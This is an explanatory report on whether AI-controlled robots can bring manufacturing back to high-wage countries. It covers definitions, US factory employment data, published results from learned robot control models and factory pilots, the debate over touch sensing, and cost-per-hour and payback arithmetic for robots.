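# AI-driven robots, manufacturing and skilled labour: forecasts of timing and the evidence on reindustrialisation

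## What is being forecast and what is being claimed

Factories have used industrial robots since the early 1960s, mostly to weld car bodies, spray paint and carry parts between machines. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade body, reports in *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026) that Western European manufacturers had 267 robots for every 10,000 employees in 2024. In the past few years, companies have begun to run robots with neural networks related to those behind chatbots, hoping that the robots can learn new jobs from examples instead of needing weeks of programming. Meanwhile, politicians in high-wage countries, above all the United States, have promised to bring back factories that left for cheaper places. People now often connect the two, claiming that AI-run robots will bring the factories back and revive factory work.

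### Three claims

That promise contains a claim about capability, a claim about location and a claim about jobs, and each needs its own evidence.

The capability claim is that robots will be able to do most factory and trade work by a given year, but the predicted dates are far apart. The chief executive of the robot maker Neura Robotics expects this within two to five years, according to Tom's Guide in *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*. Jian Zhou, who runs the Chinese company UBTech, expects humanoid robots to take over most physical and repetitive work gradually, within 20 years, as DIGITIMES reported in *UBTech CEO says robots will take over most physical jobs* (2026). The head of Unitree, another Chinese maker, predicts only a major AI breakthrough, in two to three years, and The Jerusalem Post, in *Unitree CEO predicts AI breakthrough for humanoid robots*, adds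 that humanoids remain far from mass deployment. All three executives sell robots, and they are forecasting different events. A laboratory breakthrough, the ability to do a task and the replacement of workers could easily happen a decade apart.

The claim about location is that robots make manufacturing in high-wage countries profitable again. The International Federation of Robotics says in *Industrial robots* that robots already let companies in these countries bring back work they had sent to countries with cheaper labour. In *Robots could boost US manufacturing as America races to keep pace* (Compton and Curto, 2026), Heather Carroll, an executive at the American company Path Robotics, says the United States needs automation to expand domestic manufacturing. Her claim is weaker than the federation's, because automation could be necessary for that expansion without being sufficient.

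The jobs claim is that employment will return with the factories. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, collects some bold versions of it. Peter Navarro, Donald Trump's trade adviser, said in 2017 that the administration envisioned an economy with 20 percent of the workforce in manufacturing, as in Germany. In April 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CBS that iPhone assembly, with its "army of millions and millions of human beings", was coming to America. But he said in the same interview that machines would do this work, and that the jobs for Americans would be as the mechanics and electricians who maintain them.

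An invented example shows how one of these claims can be true without the others. A company makes washing machines for American customers and employs 1,000 people in a country where an hour of factory labour costs $6. In Ohio it costs $30. A new robot can do every job on the line, so the capability claim is true. But if the robot costs $12 for the amount of work a person does in an hour, it is cheaper than a worker in Ohio and more expensive than a worker abroad, so the plant stays where it is. If the robot's cost falls to $4, it is cheaper than workers in both countries. Because it costs about the same in either place, wages mostly stop affecting the decision, and the company moves the plant to Ohio to save on freight, though it could instead have stayed abroad to be near its motor suppliers. The location claim is then true as well, but the Ohio plant employs 80 people, compared with 1,000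 at the original plant.

Manufacturing can also revive without better robots, because a tariff or subsidy can bring back a plant and its jobs.

### What the word "robot" covers

Most robot statistics use a definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with three or more axes, which may be fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform. An axis is one independent direction of movement, such as a turning joint, and a typical factory arm has six. Reprogrammability separates robots from older automation. *Industrial robots*, from the engineers' association IEEE, explains that a machine is a robot if engineers can switch it to working on a different part by changing its software, which excludes a transfer machine built for one purpose.

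A robot consists of an arm, its controller and the device for teaching it. It does not include the gripper or welding gun, or the fixtures that hold the workpiece. ISO has a separate term, "robot system", for an arm together with its tool, sensors and task program. A robot therefore needs additional equipment and programming before it can do any work. Supplying these and fitting the whole to a production line is called integration.

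A fixed industrial robot is an arm bolted to the floor, often fenced off. Collaborative robots, or cobots, share a workspace with people. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) applies the term both to ordinary arms with sensors that slow or stop them when a worker steps in, and to robots with padding, rounded edges and force sensors so that contact does no harm. Cobots made up about a tenth of the industrial robots installed in 2022. The IFR follows ISO in defining a mobile robot as one that travels under its own control. Examples include carts that follow markers along a factory floor and wheeled platforms with an arm on top. ISO counts the arm on such a platform as an industrial robot too.

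A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and usually two legs. The argument for this shape is that stairs, door handles and hand tools already suit human bodies, so nobody has to rebuild the workplace. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Roland Berger, describes machines for "human-designed environments". Factory floors are mostly flat, though, and some makers put the torso on wheels.

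These words all describe bodies. Most of the new optimism concerns control, which is a separate matter.

To program a fixed path, an engineer steers the arm through the job with a hand-held terminal, stores a series of positions, sets the speed between them and adds commands such as closing the gripper. The controller calculates the motion between positions, and the arm repeats it to within a fraction of a millimetre for years. The program doesn't need to include the part's location because a fixture holds every part in the same spot. If the part shifts by a few centimetres, the gripper misses it. A camera can measure the shift so that the controller can correct the path, but an engineer first has to work out what may vary and by how much.

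Under learned control, a neural network receives the camera images and joint positions, calculates the next short stretch of movement, and repeats this many times during the task, instead of following a stored path. Engineers train it on recordings of the task, often made by people who steer the robot remotely. A robot foundation model is a network of this sort trained on data from many robots and many tasks. It also takes instructions in words, and its developers hope that it will need only a few examples of a new job, or none. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes the change as one from fixed, repetitive tasks in controlled settings to robots that can perceive, learn and respond to more complex surroundings. Learned control is less predictable than a fixed program, which an engineer can read line by line to know what the arm will do in every cycle. A network succeeds only some of the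 time, and engineers can find out how often only by running the robot and counting the failures.

A robot with any type of body can use either kind of control. A humanoid on a stage may be replaying a stored dance, and a fixed arm in a warehouse may run on a foundation model. The ISO definition does not specify how a robot's movements are generated, so a rising count of robots is not by itself evidence that factories are using AI.

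### Factory trades and construction trades

Forecasts about "trade work" or "every physical task" cover people who work in very different places. The skilled trades are manual occupations that take years of training. In a factory, machinists set up and run the lathes and milling machines that cut metal to size, and toolmakers make the moulds, dies and fixtures that other machines need. Welders join metal, and maintenance technicians keep the equipment running, including robots. Electricians, plumbers and pipefitters belong to the construction trades and install wiring and pipes in buildings, where the layout differs from one job to the next. The two groups overlap, since large plants employ electricians and many welders work on building sites.

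A manufacturer can rearrange a production line to suit a robot, but a building site changes from week to week. The distinction between factory and construction work also matters for the jobs claim. Building a factory employs construction trades for a few years, while running it employs factory trades and production workers (the people who make and handle the goods) for as long as it stays open. Adding the two together would therefore mix lasting jobs with temporary ones. A White House spokesman quoted in Stanton's *TSMC Groundbreaking* kept them separate, crediting the president's policies with 117,000 manufacturing jobs and over 100,000 factory construction jobs since the start of 2026.

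### Moving production, and measuring whether it has moved

Offshoring means moving production to another country, usually one with lower wages, and reshoring means moving it back. In *How is American manufacturing evolving with AI and robotics?* (Tkacik, 2026), Ilya Kovalenko, an engineer at Penn State University, attributes the push to reshore to the COVID-19 pandemic and its shortages, which showed how much the United States relied on factories in other countries.

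Neither word covers the plant that never leaves. GE Appliances uses AI to keep an American factory competitive, Hsu (2026) reports in *Made in America*, and the assembly lines at its cooking-appliance plant in Georgia have cameras trained to detect errors. If this keeps production in Georgia that would otherwise have gone abroad, the location claim gains some support, yet no company has reshored anything. (The cameras are also AI without a robot.)

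Reindustrialisation is the wider term for a lasting rise in a country's manufacturing, regardless of who owns the factories or where they were before. There are at least seven ways to measure it.

| Measure | What it counts | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | People on manufacturers' payrolls | Can fall during a boom if output per worker rises faster than output |
| Output | Volume of goods made, after inflation | Can grow with hardly any hiring; statisticians revise it later |
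| Value added as a share of GDP | Factories' sales minus what they buy in, compared with the whole economy | Falls when services grow faster or goods get cheaper |
| Factory construction | Spending on new plants | Runs years ahead of production and drops once the plants open |
| Equipment investment | Spending on machines, including robots | May replace workers or worn-out machines without adding capacity |
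| Import share | Imports as a part of what the country buys | Also moves with exchange rates and consumer demand |
| Announced projects | What companies have pledged to build | Companies delay, shrink and cancel projects |

Measures of manufacturing sometimes diverge because they count different things. Gross output includes the value of purchased materials, so oil refining is near the top of the Roosevelt Institute's ranking of American manufacturing industries by output, while pharmaceuticals lead by value added. In 2023, manufacturing ranked second among all sectors of the economy by gross output and sixth by employment.

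Construction spending and factory employment sometimes diverge because of timing. Annual spending on factory construction nearly tripled between 2021 and the end of 2024, helped by federal subsidies, but had produced no large rise in factory jobs by then. By late 2026 the pattern had reversed. Scott Laing, an economist at the University at Buffalo, told Stanton that factory employment was back at its January 2025 level while construction spending was about 20 percent lower than a year before.

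Announcements are the least reliable of the seven. Tkacik writes that American manufacturing has received "trillions of dollars of investment" since the start of 2026, yet in October spending on factory construction ran at about $169 billion a year. Spending on machinery adds to that, but most of the difference must be money that companies and governments have promised but not yet spent.

The White House reports in *Rebuilding America's International Trade Policy* (2026) that China's share of American imports fell to 9.3 percent in the first ten months of 2025, close to its level in 2000. That share falls whether buyers replace a Chinese supplier with one in Vietnam or one in Ohio, so the decline alone does not show that manufacturing has returned to the United States.

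The same measure can show growth or decline depending on the starting date. In August, Paul (2026) calculated in *Factory Jobs, Charted* that factories had added 31,000 jobs since the start of the year, lost about 62,000 since January 2025 and gained 1.17 million since the low point after the 2008 financial crisis. Revisions matter too. Chinn (2026) noted in *Manufacturing Triumph Not So Triumphant* that measured growth in manufacturing output since January 2025 shrank from 4 percent to 2.6 percent when the Federal Reserve updated its series.

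Robot density, the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees, measures automation and does not belong on the list. It was 204 in North America and 131 in Asia in 2024. Our World in Data explains in *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* (2026) that the number of employees stands in for the size of the industry. It charts the same IFR data per 1,000 employees, so its figures are ten times smaller. Robot density can rise simply because factory employment falls. If a country with 200 robots per 10,000 employees lost a tenth of its factory workers and added no robots, its density would rise to 222.

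### The American record since 1979

American factory employment peaked at 19.6 million in June 1979, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Manufacturing's share of non-farm jobs had peaked much earlier, at 32 percent in May 1953, excluding the Second World War. Over the quarter of a century between the two peaks, the share fell while the number of factory workers grew.

Recessions in the early 1980s eliminated almost three million factory jobs. From 1983 to 2000, factory employment stayed between 16.7 and 18.1 million, with no clear trend. It then fell by a third in ten years, from 17.3 million in January 2000 to 11.5 million in early 2010. About half of that loss came by the end of 2003, well before the financial crisis, when employment was 14.3 million. Employment recovered to 12.8 million by June 2019 and was slightly below that in November 2026.

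Manufacturing's inflation-adjusted value added, by contrast, grew about as fast as the rest of the economy from the late 1970s until the recession that began at the end of 2007, according to RealClearPolicy's *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Jobs* (2018). BloombergQuint's *U.S. Manufacturing Isn't Beating China But It's Not Doomed* (2018) reported that real factory output by 2018 was more than twice its 1979 level, with seven million fewer workers. Output per worker had therefore more than tripled. Handley (2024) shows the same pattern back to 1947, with manufacturing's share of employment falling as value added per worker rose.

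Statisticians count a faster computer at the same price as more output, so the electronics industry raises measured manufacturing output by more than its sales would suggest. Growth has also been much slower since 2000. *Job Creation in the Manufacturing Revival*, a Congressional Research Service report, found that output rose about 24 percent in the decade after 2009, with most of the increase coming before the end of 2014. Output therefore did not grow unusually fast in the years of the heaviest job losses, which makes it harder to attribute those losses to better machines alone.

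Manufacturing's share of GDP has shrunk even as its output has grown. *Strengthening the United States Defense Industrial Base* (White House, 2026) puts the share at 16 percent in 1997 and 10 percent in 2024. It fell partly because factory goods have become cheaper relative to services such as health care.

Navarro's 20 percent of the workforce would be about 32 million factory workers today. According to the Roosevelt Institute, the administration's target now seems to be 16 percent. That would still be nearly 26 million, twice the present number and about six million above the 1979 peak. Paul, who heads the Alliance for American Manufacturing, a group that campaigns for domestic factories and defends tariffs, writes that factory employment will never return to that peak.

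## What robots run by learned models can do in a factory

Forecasts that robots will soon do most factory work depend on learned control. In 2025 and 2026, several companies published success rates and running times for robots that use it, including a few figures measured in working car plants. Nearly all the figures come from the companies that make the robots or the models.

### How developers build a robot model

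A robot foundation model usually starts as a network that has learned from the internet to describe pictures and answer questions about them, so it can already tell a washer from a bolt. Developers then train it further until it also produces movements. Engineers call the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA, because it turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that Google DeepMind's VLA can now control a whole humanoid, including its legs and fingers.

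Most of the examples of movement come from demonstrations in which a person operates the robot by remote control. A computer records the camera images, joint positions and operator's commands many times a second. In training, the network predicts the operator's next movement from the recorded images. If it predicts a 4-degree turn of the elbow but the operator turned it by 6 degrees, the training software adjusts the network so that its prediction for a similar image is closer to 6.

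Remote control is an expensive way to collect data, since every recorded hour occupies a robot and an operator. It also produces slow, awkward movements, because operators usually can't feel what the robot touches, and they see it with a delay. *GEN-1*, published in April 2026 by the American startup Generalist, describes a model pretrained instead on half a million hours of data from devices that people wear while they do things with their own hands. The pretraining included no robot data. Engineers then adapted the model to a particular robot and task using about an hour of recordings from that robot.

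The American company Physical Intelligence trained *π0.7* (2026) on data from many kinds of robot, on human data and on recordings of robots' own attempts, including bad ones. The company found that simply pooling all this gives poor results, so its engineers attach a description to each recording. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* explains that they can label a slow or failed attempt as such instead of throwing it away.

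If a robot has only learned to copy people, a small error puts its gripper somewhere no demonstrator's gripper ever was, which makes its next prediction worse, and the errors build up. One way to correct this is reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts the job repeatedly, software or a person scores each attempt, and further training makes the movements that led to quick successes more likely. Physical Intelligence applied this to an earlier model in November 2025 to raise its success rate and output. The company had to tune a separate specialised model for each job, but by April 2026 a single π0.7 model matched those specialised models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes.

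Each new camera image shows the vision-language-action model (VLA) the result of its last movement, so the robot can correct its grip when a part slips. For jobs lasting several minutes, DeepMind adds a second model that breaks the job into steps, passes them to the VLA one at a time and checks whether each is finished. Nvidia's GR00T 2 works with a planner in much the same way, 易 (2026) reports in *刚被判“死刑”的具身模型，被谷歌救了？*, an article for the Chinese outlet Huxiu.

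### How well the newest models do

GEN-1 has the best published results on simple handling jobs. Generalist reports an average success rate of 99 percent on tasks such as folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners. Its previous model averaged 64 percent on the same tasks, and a version without pretraining averaged 19 percent, so most of the skill evidently comes from the wearable-device data. The robot folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for earlier models, but Generalist doesn't say how long a person takes.

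Generalist also filmed long runs without human help, including 86 T-shirts and more than 1,800 blocks in a row. At 95 percent confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3.4 percent after 86 straight successes, and about 0.17 percent after 1,800. The T-shirt run is therefore fairly weak evidence of factory-grade reliability and the block run is much stronger, although Generalist chose which runs to show. The company acknowledges that other tasks it tried did not reach a 99 percent success rate, and that some jobs would need a higher rate than that.

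Success rates are much lower when the robot or the surroundings are new. π0.7 folded T-shirts on an industrial arm for which the company had collected no folding data, and succeeded 80 percent of the time. Figure, an American maker of humanoids, tested its robots on tidying, towel folding and bed-making in 30 homes where they had not trained. Salvador (2026) reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that they completed 56 percent of the trials, compared with 9 percent for a model without the company's dataset of human behaviour. According to All About Industries' *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly*, humanoids made by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi succeed 98 percent of the time at an assembly job in the company's own production, while its robot model scores 57.4 percent on a general benchmark. Those two tests differ in more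 than familiarity, but a factory can at least give robots familiar work, because it repeats the same job thousands of times.

General AI models have started to control robots too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, averaged 64.9 percent on the 42 tasks of RoboDojo Sim, a simulated benchmark, ahead of most models built specially for robots. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 percent. 易 adds that Claude has also driven real robots to unscrew bottle caps and solve a Rubik's cube, without special training for some of the tasks. If this continues, robots could improve as fast as general AI does, rather than as fast as companies collect robot data. A 65 percent score in simulation is still far below what a production line needs. Fast, continuous control of contact also remains hard for these models, so DeepMind and Nvidia keep a separate model for movement.

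### What a factory measures

A plant manager will want to know how often the robot completes a cycle, how fast it works compared with a person, how long it runs before someone has to help, and how long it takes to set up for a new job.

A robot is less likely to complete a whole cycle than any single step in it. Suppose each cycle has 20 steps, such as finding a part, gripping it, turning it and pushing it into a slot, and the robot succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, it completes all 20 steps in 82 percent of cycles (0.99^20). At one cycle a minute, about 87 of the 480 cycles in an eight-hour shift fail. The last column below assumes that a person needs three minutes to sort out each failure.

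| Success per step | Success per cycle of 20 steps | Failures per shift | Human time per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | about 87 | about 4.4 hours |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 10 | about half an hour |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | about 1 | about 3 minutes |

In the first row, one person can't quite keep two robots running. In the second, the same person could look after about 16 if their failures don't coincide. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step is therefore enough to turn a robot that needs its own minder into one that saves labour.

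If the robot detects a failed step and tries again with the same 99 percent chance of success, only one step in 10,000 fails twice. The shift's failures then drop from 87 to about one, though each retry takes a few seconds. Generalist describes a robot that, after knocking a washer out of its grip, either puts it down to grasp it again or uses its other hand. Retrying doesn't help if the part has rolled under the machine or the robot has scratched it.

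Speed matters on a line because a slow station holds up every station after it. For work that doesn't have to keep pace with a line, the useful measure is the robot's output relative to a worker's, which depends on both its speed and its success rate. A robot that works at 60 percent of a person's speed and completes 95 percent of its cycles produces 57 percent as much per hour. Over a 20-hour day, it would do more than eleven hours of a person's work.

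Time between interventions is harder to compare because companies count help differently. A laundry robot from Weave Robotics, controlled by a Physical Intelligence model, ran on its own 92 percent of the time at a dry cleaner's, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). At that rate, it would need about 38 minutes of help in an eight-hour shift. The help can also come from outside the building. Another Physical Intelligence partner, whose robots pack orders, told the company that the newer model meant less fatigue for its "remote intervention team". A robot that seems to work smoothly all day may therefore depend on someone elsewhere who regularly takes over, and the plant has to pay for that person too.

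Learned control could help most by shortening set-up, since engineers can spend weeks programming a conventional robot. Parada reports that a few hours and fewer than 200 examples are typically enough to adapt DeepMind's smaller model to a new two-armed robot. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) reports that Almond, a robot maker, got its machine to remove the rough edges from metal spacers after four days of work with Physical Intelligence's model. Like other customers, Almond recorded demonstrations, trained the model, tested it on the robot, and used the failures to choose what to record next.

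These figures cover training the model but leave out most of the integration. Before humanoids could work at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, BMW also put up safety barriers and partitions and improved the 5G coverage. By Figure's timeline, the robots reached full operation about four months after they arrived.

### Results from production lines

BMW's Spartanburg trial is the best documented use of humanoids in a car plant. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that it used two robots. They took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where conventional industrial robots welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, and BMW has published the same totals.

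Figure also reports that the job required the robots to finish a cycle in 84 seconds, place all three parts within 5 millimetres in more than 99 percent of cycles, and get through a shift with no human intervention. It doesn't state whether they met any of these targets, but its totals allow a rough check on speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours is 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds. That is a little over half the nearly 54,000 cycles that the required pace would have produced in the same time. Some of the shortfall may be time the robots spent waiting for the line, so it doesn't prove that they were slow. The forearm failed most often, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model.

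The 1,250 hours are also modest, equal to 25 weeks of ten-hour weekday shifts for one robot. BMW now plans to use the successor, Figure 03, to put parts in order for the assembly line, a manager told Automotive Manufacturing Solutions (*Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*). The BMW Group still describes its humanoid robot projects as pilots and says the robots complement its existing automation.

Mercedes-Benz has tried a similar job with a newer model, the next version of DeepMind's VLA, released in November 2026 (Parada, 2026). The model controlled Apollo 2 humanoids, made by the American company Apptronik, at plants in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Kecskemét, Hungary. The robots took parts from bins fitted with metal racks and laid them in trays in the order the assembly line would need them. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) and *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* (Dotson,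 2026) both report that the robots succeeded 96 percent of the time.

Apptronik's chief executive said that the robots needed only a few weeks of extra training and performed about as well on the line as before. This is probably the most encouraging part of the result, since robots often perform worse outside the laboratory. The 96 percent success rate is less impressive, because at one cycle a minute it would mean 19 failures in an eight-hour shift, or one every 25 minutes. 易 points out that Google has not disclosed the number of trials, how long the robots ran, how often people took over, or how the robots' pace compared with workers'.

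The Chinese company Agibot reports the most complete set of numbers. According to CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026), its G2 robot works on a production line for eight hours without an error, at 310 products an hour, and engineers can retrain it for a different product within four hours. That would be about 2,480 products in a row, which implies a failure rate below roughly 0.12 percent. Agibot also says that one operation takes 18 to 20 seconds, which limits a robot to 200 operations an hour, so the 310 products must come from more than one robot or from operations that handle several products at once. The results cover one shift and come from the manufacturer, so they are weak evidence of how reliably the robot would work over the following month.

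Direct comparisons of robots with workers are rare. UBTech gave one in January 2026, when its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, told the Financial Times that its Walker S2 humanoid was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person, and only in certain jobs, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. UBTech sells the robot, so it had no reason to understate the figure.

Customers pay for very little of this work so far. In one of the longest-running commercial contracts, the logistics company GXO pays Agility Robotics for the use of its Digit humanoids at a warehouse in Georgia. Agility said in November 2025 that the robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic totes there since the middle of 2024, which is a few hundred per working day in total. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, announced in January 2026 that it plans to have the Atlas humanoid start sequencing parts at a Hyundai plant in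 Georgia in 2028.

Dina (2026) reported in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that the company was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion in October 2026 but had no revenue. Some of its partners have paying customers. One of them, Actor, runs a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck with nobody in the cab, which Physical Intelligence describes as a commercial deployment. The first revenue from learned control may therefore come from machines that are not humanoid.

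### The dispute over touch

Loading sheet metal and sorting parts are among the easier jobs in a car plant. Much of final assembly involves fitting clips, cables and screws, and some roboticists doubt that current training methods will ever teach robots to do this.

The best-known sceptic is Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he criticised companies that hope to teach robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and video does not record what they detect. Brooks cited an experiment in which a person took about four times as long to pick up and light a match after researchers numbed their fingertips, although the person could still see normally and had decades of practice.

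He also had an argument from the history of AI. Neural networks mastered speech and images after engineers had spent decades working out how to record, store and process sound and pictures. No comparable technology exists for touch, so in his view collecting more video means collecting more of the wrong data. (Brooks has a commercial interest here as well, since his present company makes wheeled warehouse robots.)

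One reply is that people can do a lot without touch. An operator steering a robot remotely usually feels nothing through the controls, yet experienced operators working by sight alone matched π0.7's 80 percent at folding T-shirts on their first try with the industrial arm. Remote operation still supports Brooks in one respect, because operators who can't feel what they are doing are slow and clumsy, and a robot that learns from them starts out clumsy too. Generalist's wearable devices avoid this problem by recording people who can feel what they are doing, although the recordings don't contain everything they feel.

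DeepMind's results since then are mixed. Parada describes Gemini Robotics 2's inputs as vision and language. In the July tests, it did better with simple two-fingered grippers, which succeeded in 74 to 90 percent of trials, than with five-fingered hands. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the hands tied a rubbish bag in 44 percent of trials and closed a ziplock bag in 40 percent. Their success rate was 92 percent for unscrewing a light bulb but only 36 percent for screwing one in. That is roughly the difference to expect if Brooks is right, since a person finds the start of a thread mainly by feel, while unscrewing needs only a grip and a twist.

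The November version did much better on some delicate tasks. The success rate rose from 5 to 100 percent for picking up pastries with tongs, from 0 to 93 percent for closing the lid of a toolbox, and from 0 to 70 percent for untying a bow. (Sources disagree about the overall improvement. 易 reports that success rates rose by 30 to 100 percent relative to the previous model, while Dotson reports that the success rates themselves were 30 to 100 percent.) Gains this large within four months suggest that these methods have not reached their limit, but none of the three tasks depends on feel as much as starting a screw does.

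Other researchers are adding a sense of touch. *FM-VLA* (2026) gives a robot model a memory of past contact forces, for jobs that involve a lot of contact. If such additions work, Brooks will have been right that touch matters but too pessimistic about how soon robots could learn to use it. The pilots at BMW and Mercedes can't settle the question, because a robot putting a part in a tray can get most of the information it needs from a camera. By contrast, when a worker pushes a cable connector into its socket behind a dashboard, the hand hides the point of contact, and the worker knows the connector is in place by feeling it click.

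## When a robot costs less than a worker

A factory will usually buy a robot only if it can do a job for less than the person doing it now. Robots differ in how many hours they run and how much they get done, so the purchase price alone isn't enough to make this comparison. The figure to compare with a wage is the cost per human-equivalent hour, which is what the factory pays for a robot to do as much work as a person does in an hour.

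### The formula

Cost per human-equivalent hour = (yearly capital cost + maintenance + supervision) ÷ (productive hours per year × speed relative to a person)

The capital cost includes the robot and its integration. The yearly capital cost is what the factory would pay if it borrowed the total and repaid it in equal yearly instalments over the robot's life. Productive hours exclude time the robot spends charging, broken or waiting for parts, and failed cycles count as lost speed.

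Suppose a robot costs $100,000 to buy and another $100,000 to integrate, and lasts five years. At 10 percent interest, the repayments are about $52,800 a year (200,000 × 0.1 ÷ (1 − 1.1^−5)), and upkeep adds $20,000 a year. If the robot works 4,000 hours a year, or roughly two shifts, each hour costs about $18. Compared with an American worker who costs $30 an hour including benefits, the robot saves about $12 an hour if it works as fast as a person. If it works at half that speed, the factory needs two robot hours to replace one hour of the worker's labour, which costs about $36, or $6 more than the worker.

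The table halves and doubles one input at a time.

| Input | Value in the example | Hourly cost if halved | Hourly cost if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to a person | 100% | $36 | $9 |
| Productive hours per year | 4,000 | $36 | $9 |
| Robot's life | 5 years | $29 | $13 |
| Price of the robot | $100,000 | $15 | $25 |
| Cost of integration | $100,000 | $15 | $25 |
| Upkeep per year | $20,000 | $16 | $23 |
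| Interest rate | 10% | $17 | $22 |

The robot's speed and working hours matter most because the whole cost is divided by them, while each of the other inputs changes only part of it. Even if the robot were free, the factory would still pay about $12 an hour for integration and upkeep. Longer hours can lower the cost only to a point, because 8,000 hours a year is already about 22 hours a day.

The example leaves out supervision, which can easily cost more than the upkeep. If a technician who costs $30 an hour looks after four of these robots, each robot hour costs $7.50 more. If the robots work at half a person's speed, that adds $15 to the cost of the work a person does in an hour.

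### Why companies want their money back quickly

Many managers use a simpler measure, the payback period, which is the upfront cost divided by the yearly saving. At full speed, the robot in the example replaces 4,000 hours of work a year, worth $120,000, and costs $20,000 a year to maintain. It therefore saves $100,000 a year and recovers its upfront cost of $200,000 in two years. At half speed it saves only $40,000 a year and takes five years to recover that cost, by which time it is worn out.

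A two-year payback limit is strict. A $200,000 machine that saves $100,000 a year for five years only just meets it, yet earns a return of about 41 percent a year. A company that applies this limit will reject this robot wherever labour costs less than $30 an hour, even though, by the formula, the robot is cheaper than any worker who costs more than $18 an hour.

There are good reasons for this caution. The customer may redesign the product before the robot has paid for itself, or the robot may turn out slower than the seller promised. Waiting can also save money if prices are falling. The research firm IDTechEx expects the average price of a humanoid to drop from $114,700 in 2024 to about $37,000 by 2030, or about 17 percent a year, according to *Humanoid robots closer to commercial reality* (Malinga, 2026). Sellers seem to know that buyers want a quick return. Peggy Johnson, the chief executive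 of Agility Robotics, has said that the company is aiming for a return in under two years against a worker who costs $30 an hour, according to *Agility Robotics Digit Review*, a blog post by the robot reseller Robozaps.

### Integration and small batches

Manufacturers build robot arms by the thousand, but engineers often have to integrate them from scratch for each production line, so integration often costs at least as much as the robot.

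In *Models Matter*, Voigt and Haddadin (2026) break down the cost of a deliberately simple installation that automated three assembly jobs and one inspection job from German manufacturers. The arm, with its gripper and controller, cost $30,000. Mounting hardware, safety documents and consumables came to about $10,000, and they budgeted another $20,000 for engineers' time, tooling and contingencies. These extras doubled the price to about $60,000, even though the installation had no cameras, custom grippers or purpose-built work cell, which they acknowledge industrial installations typically need.

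One estimate of the robot's cost is $12 per human-equivalent hour. The $60,000 system works for 20,000 hours, which comes to $3 an hour, but the arm works at about a quarter of a person's speed, so it needs about four hours to do an hour of human work. The estimate leaves out interest, repairs and supervision, and each dollar these add per robot hour would raise it by $4. For example, one technician paid $30 an hour to look after ten arms would add $3 per robot hour, doubling the estimate to $24.

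Integration is a fixed cost, so it adds more to the cost of each part when the batch is small. $100,000 of integration adds 10 cents per part in a batch of a million, but $20 per part in a batch of 5,000.

Changing the product brings back some of the cost even when the robot is already in place. In one of Voigt and Haddadin's jobs, the robot assembles grippers for bottling machines from 12 parts. A person spent about eight hours teaching it 172 positions, and it then practised for about three hours. A worker could have finished about 600 grippers in that time. The robot takes 4 minutes 20 seconds per gripper, compared with 1 minute 5 seconds for a worker. At $30 an hour, a gripper costs 54 cents to assemble by hand. At $12 it costs the robot's owner 22 cents. If the person who teaches the robot costs $100 an hour, the factory has to make about 2,500 grippers of the same design before the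 switch pays off.

Many factories make fewer than 2,500 units of any product before its design changes. Roland Berger finds that the jobs still done by hand mostly involve either many variants in small numbers or flexible parts such as cables and hoses. Its examples include unpacking components, hanging parts on conveyors and gathering the right set of parts for each product.

### What learned control could make cheaper

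Learned control should reduce the cost of programming and could replace some fixtures. It does not lower the price of safety barriers, and the long trial runs it needs may make testing more expensive.

The evidence that set-up is getting faster is fairly good. Robot companies report adapting their models in a few hours or days, and Voigt and Haddadin needed between 15 minutes and two days to set up each of their four jobs. The robot learned each step within half an hour. It then completed 50 runs in a row without a failure in three of the jobs, and in the fourth, one step failed once.

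However, their robot only tuned 33 numbers, such as how hard to push and how much to wiggle, within an insertion procedure that engineers had designed. It didn't use a foundation model. People also taught it the positions by hand, and fixtures held the parts. When Voigt and Haddadin gave 22 insertion tasks to neural networks without this procedure, the best method succeeded only about 40 percent of the time on average. Those networks were small and trained from scratch, so the result is weak evidence about large pretrained models. (Haddadin also co-founded Franka Emika, the company that developed the arms.) Still, the clearest case of cheap set-up for precise assembly used engineering knowledge instead of replacing it with data.

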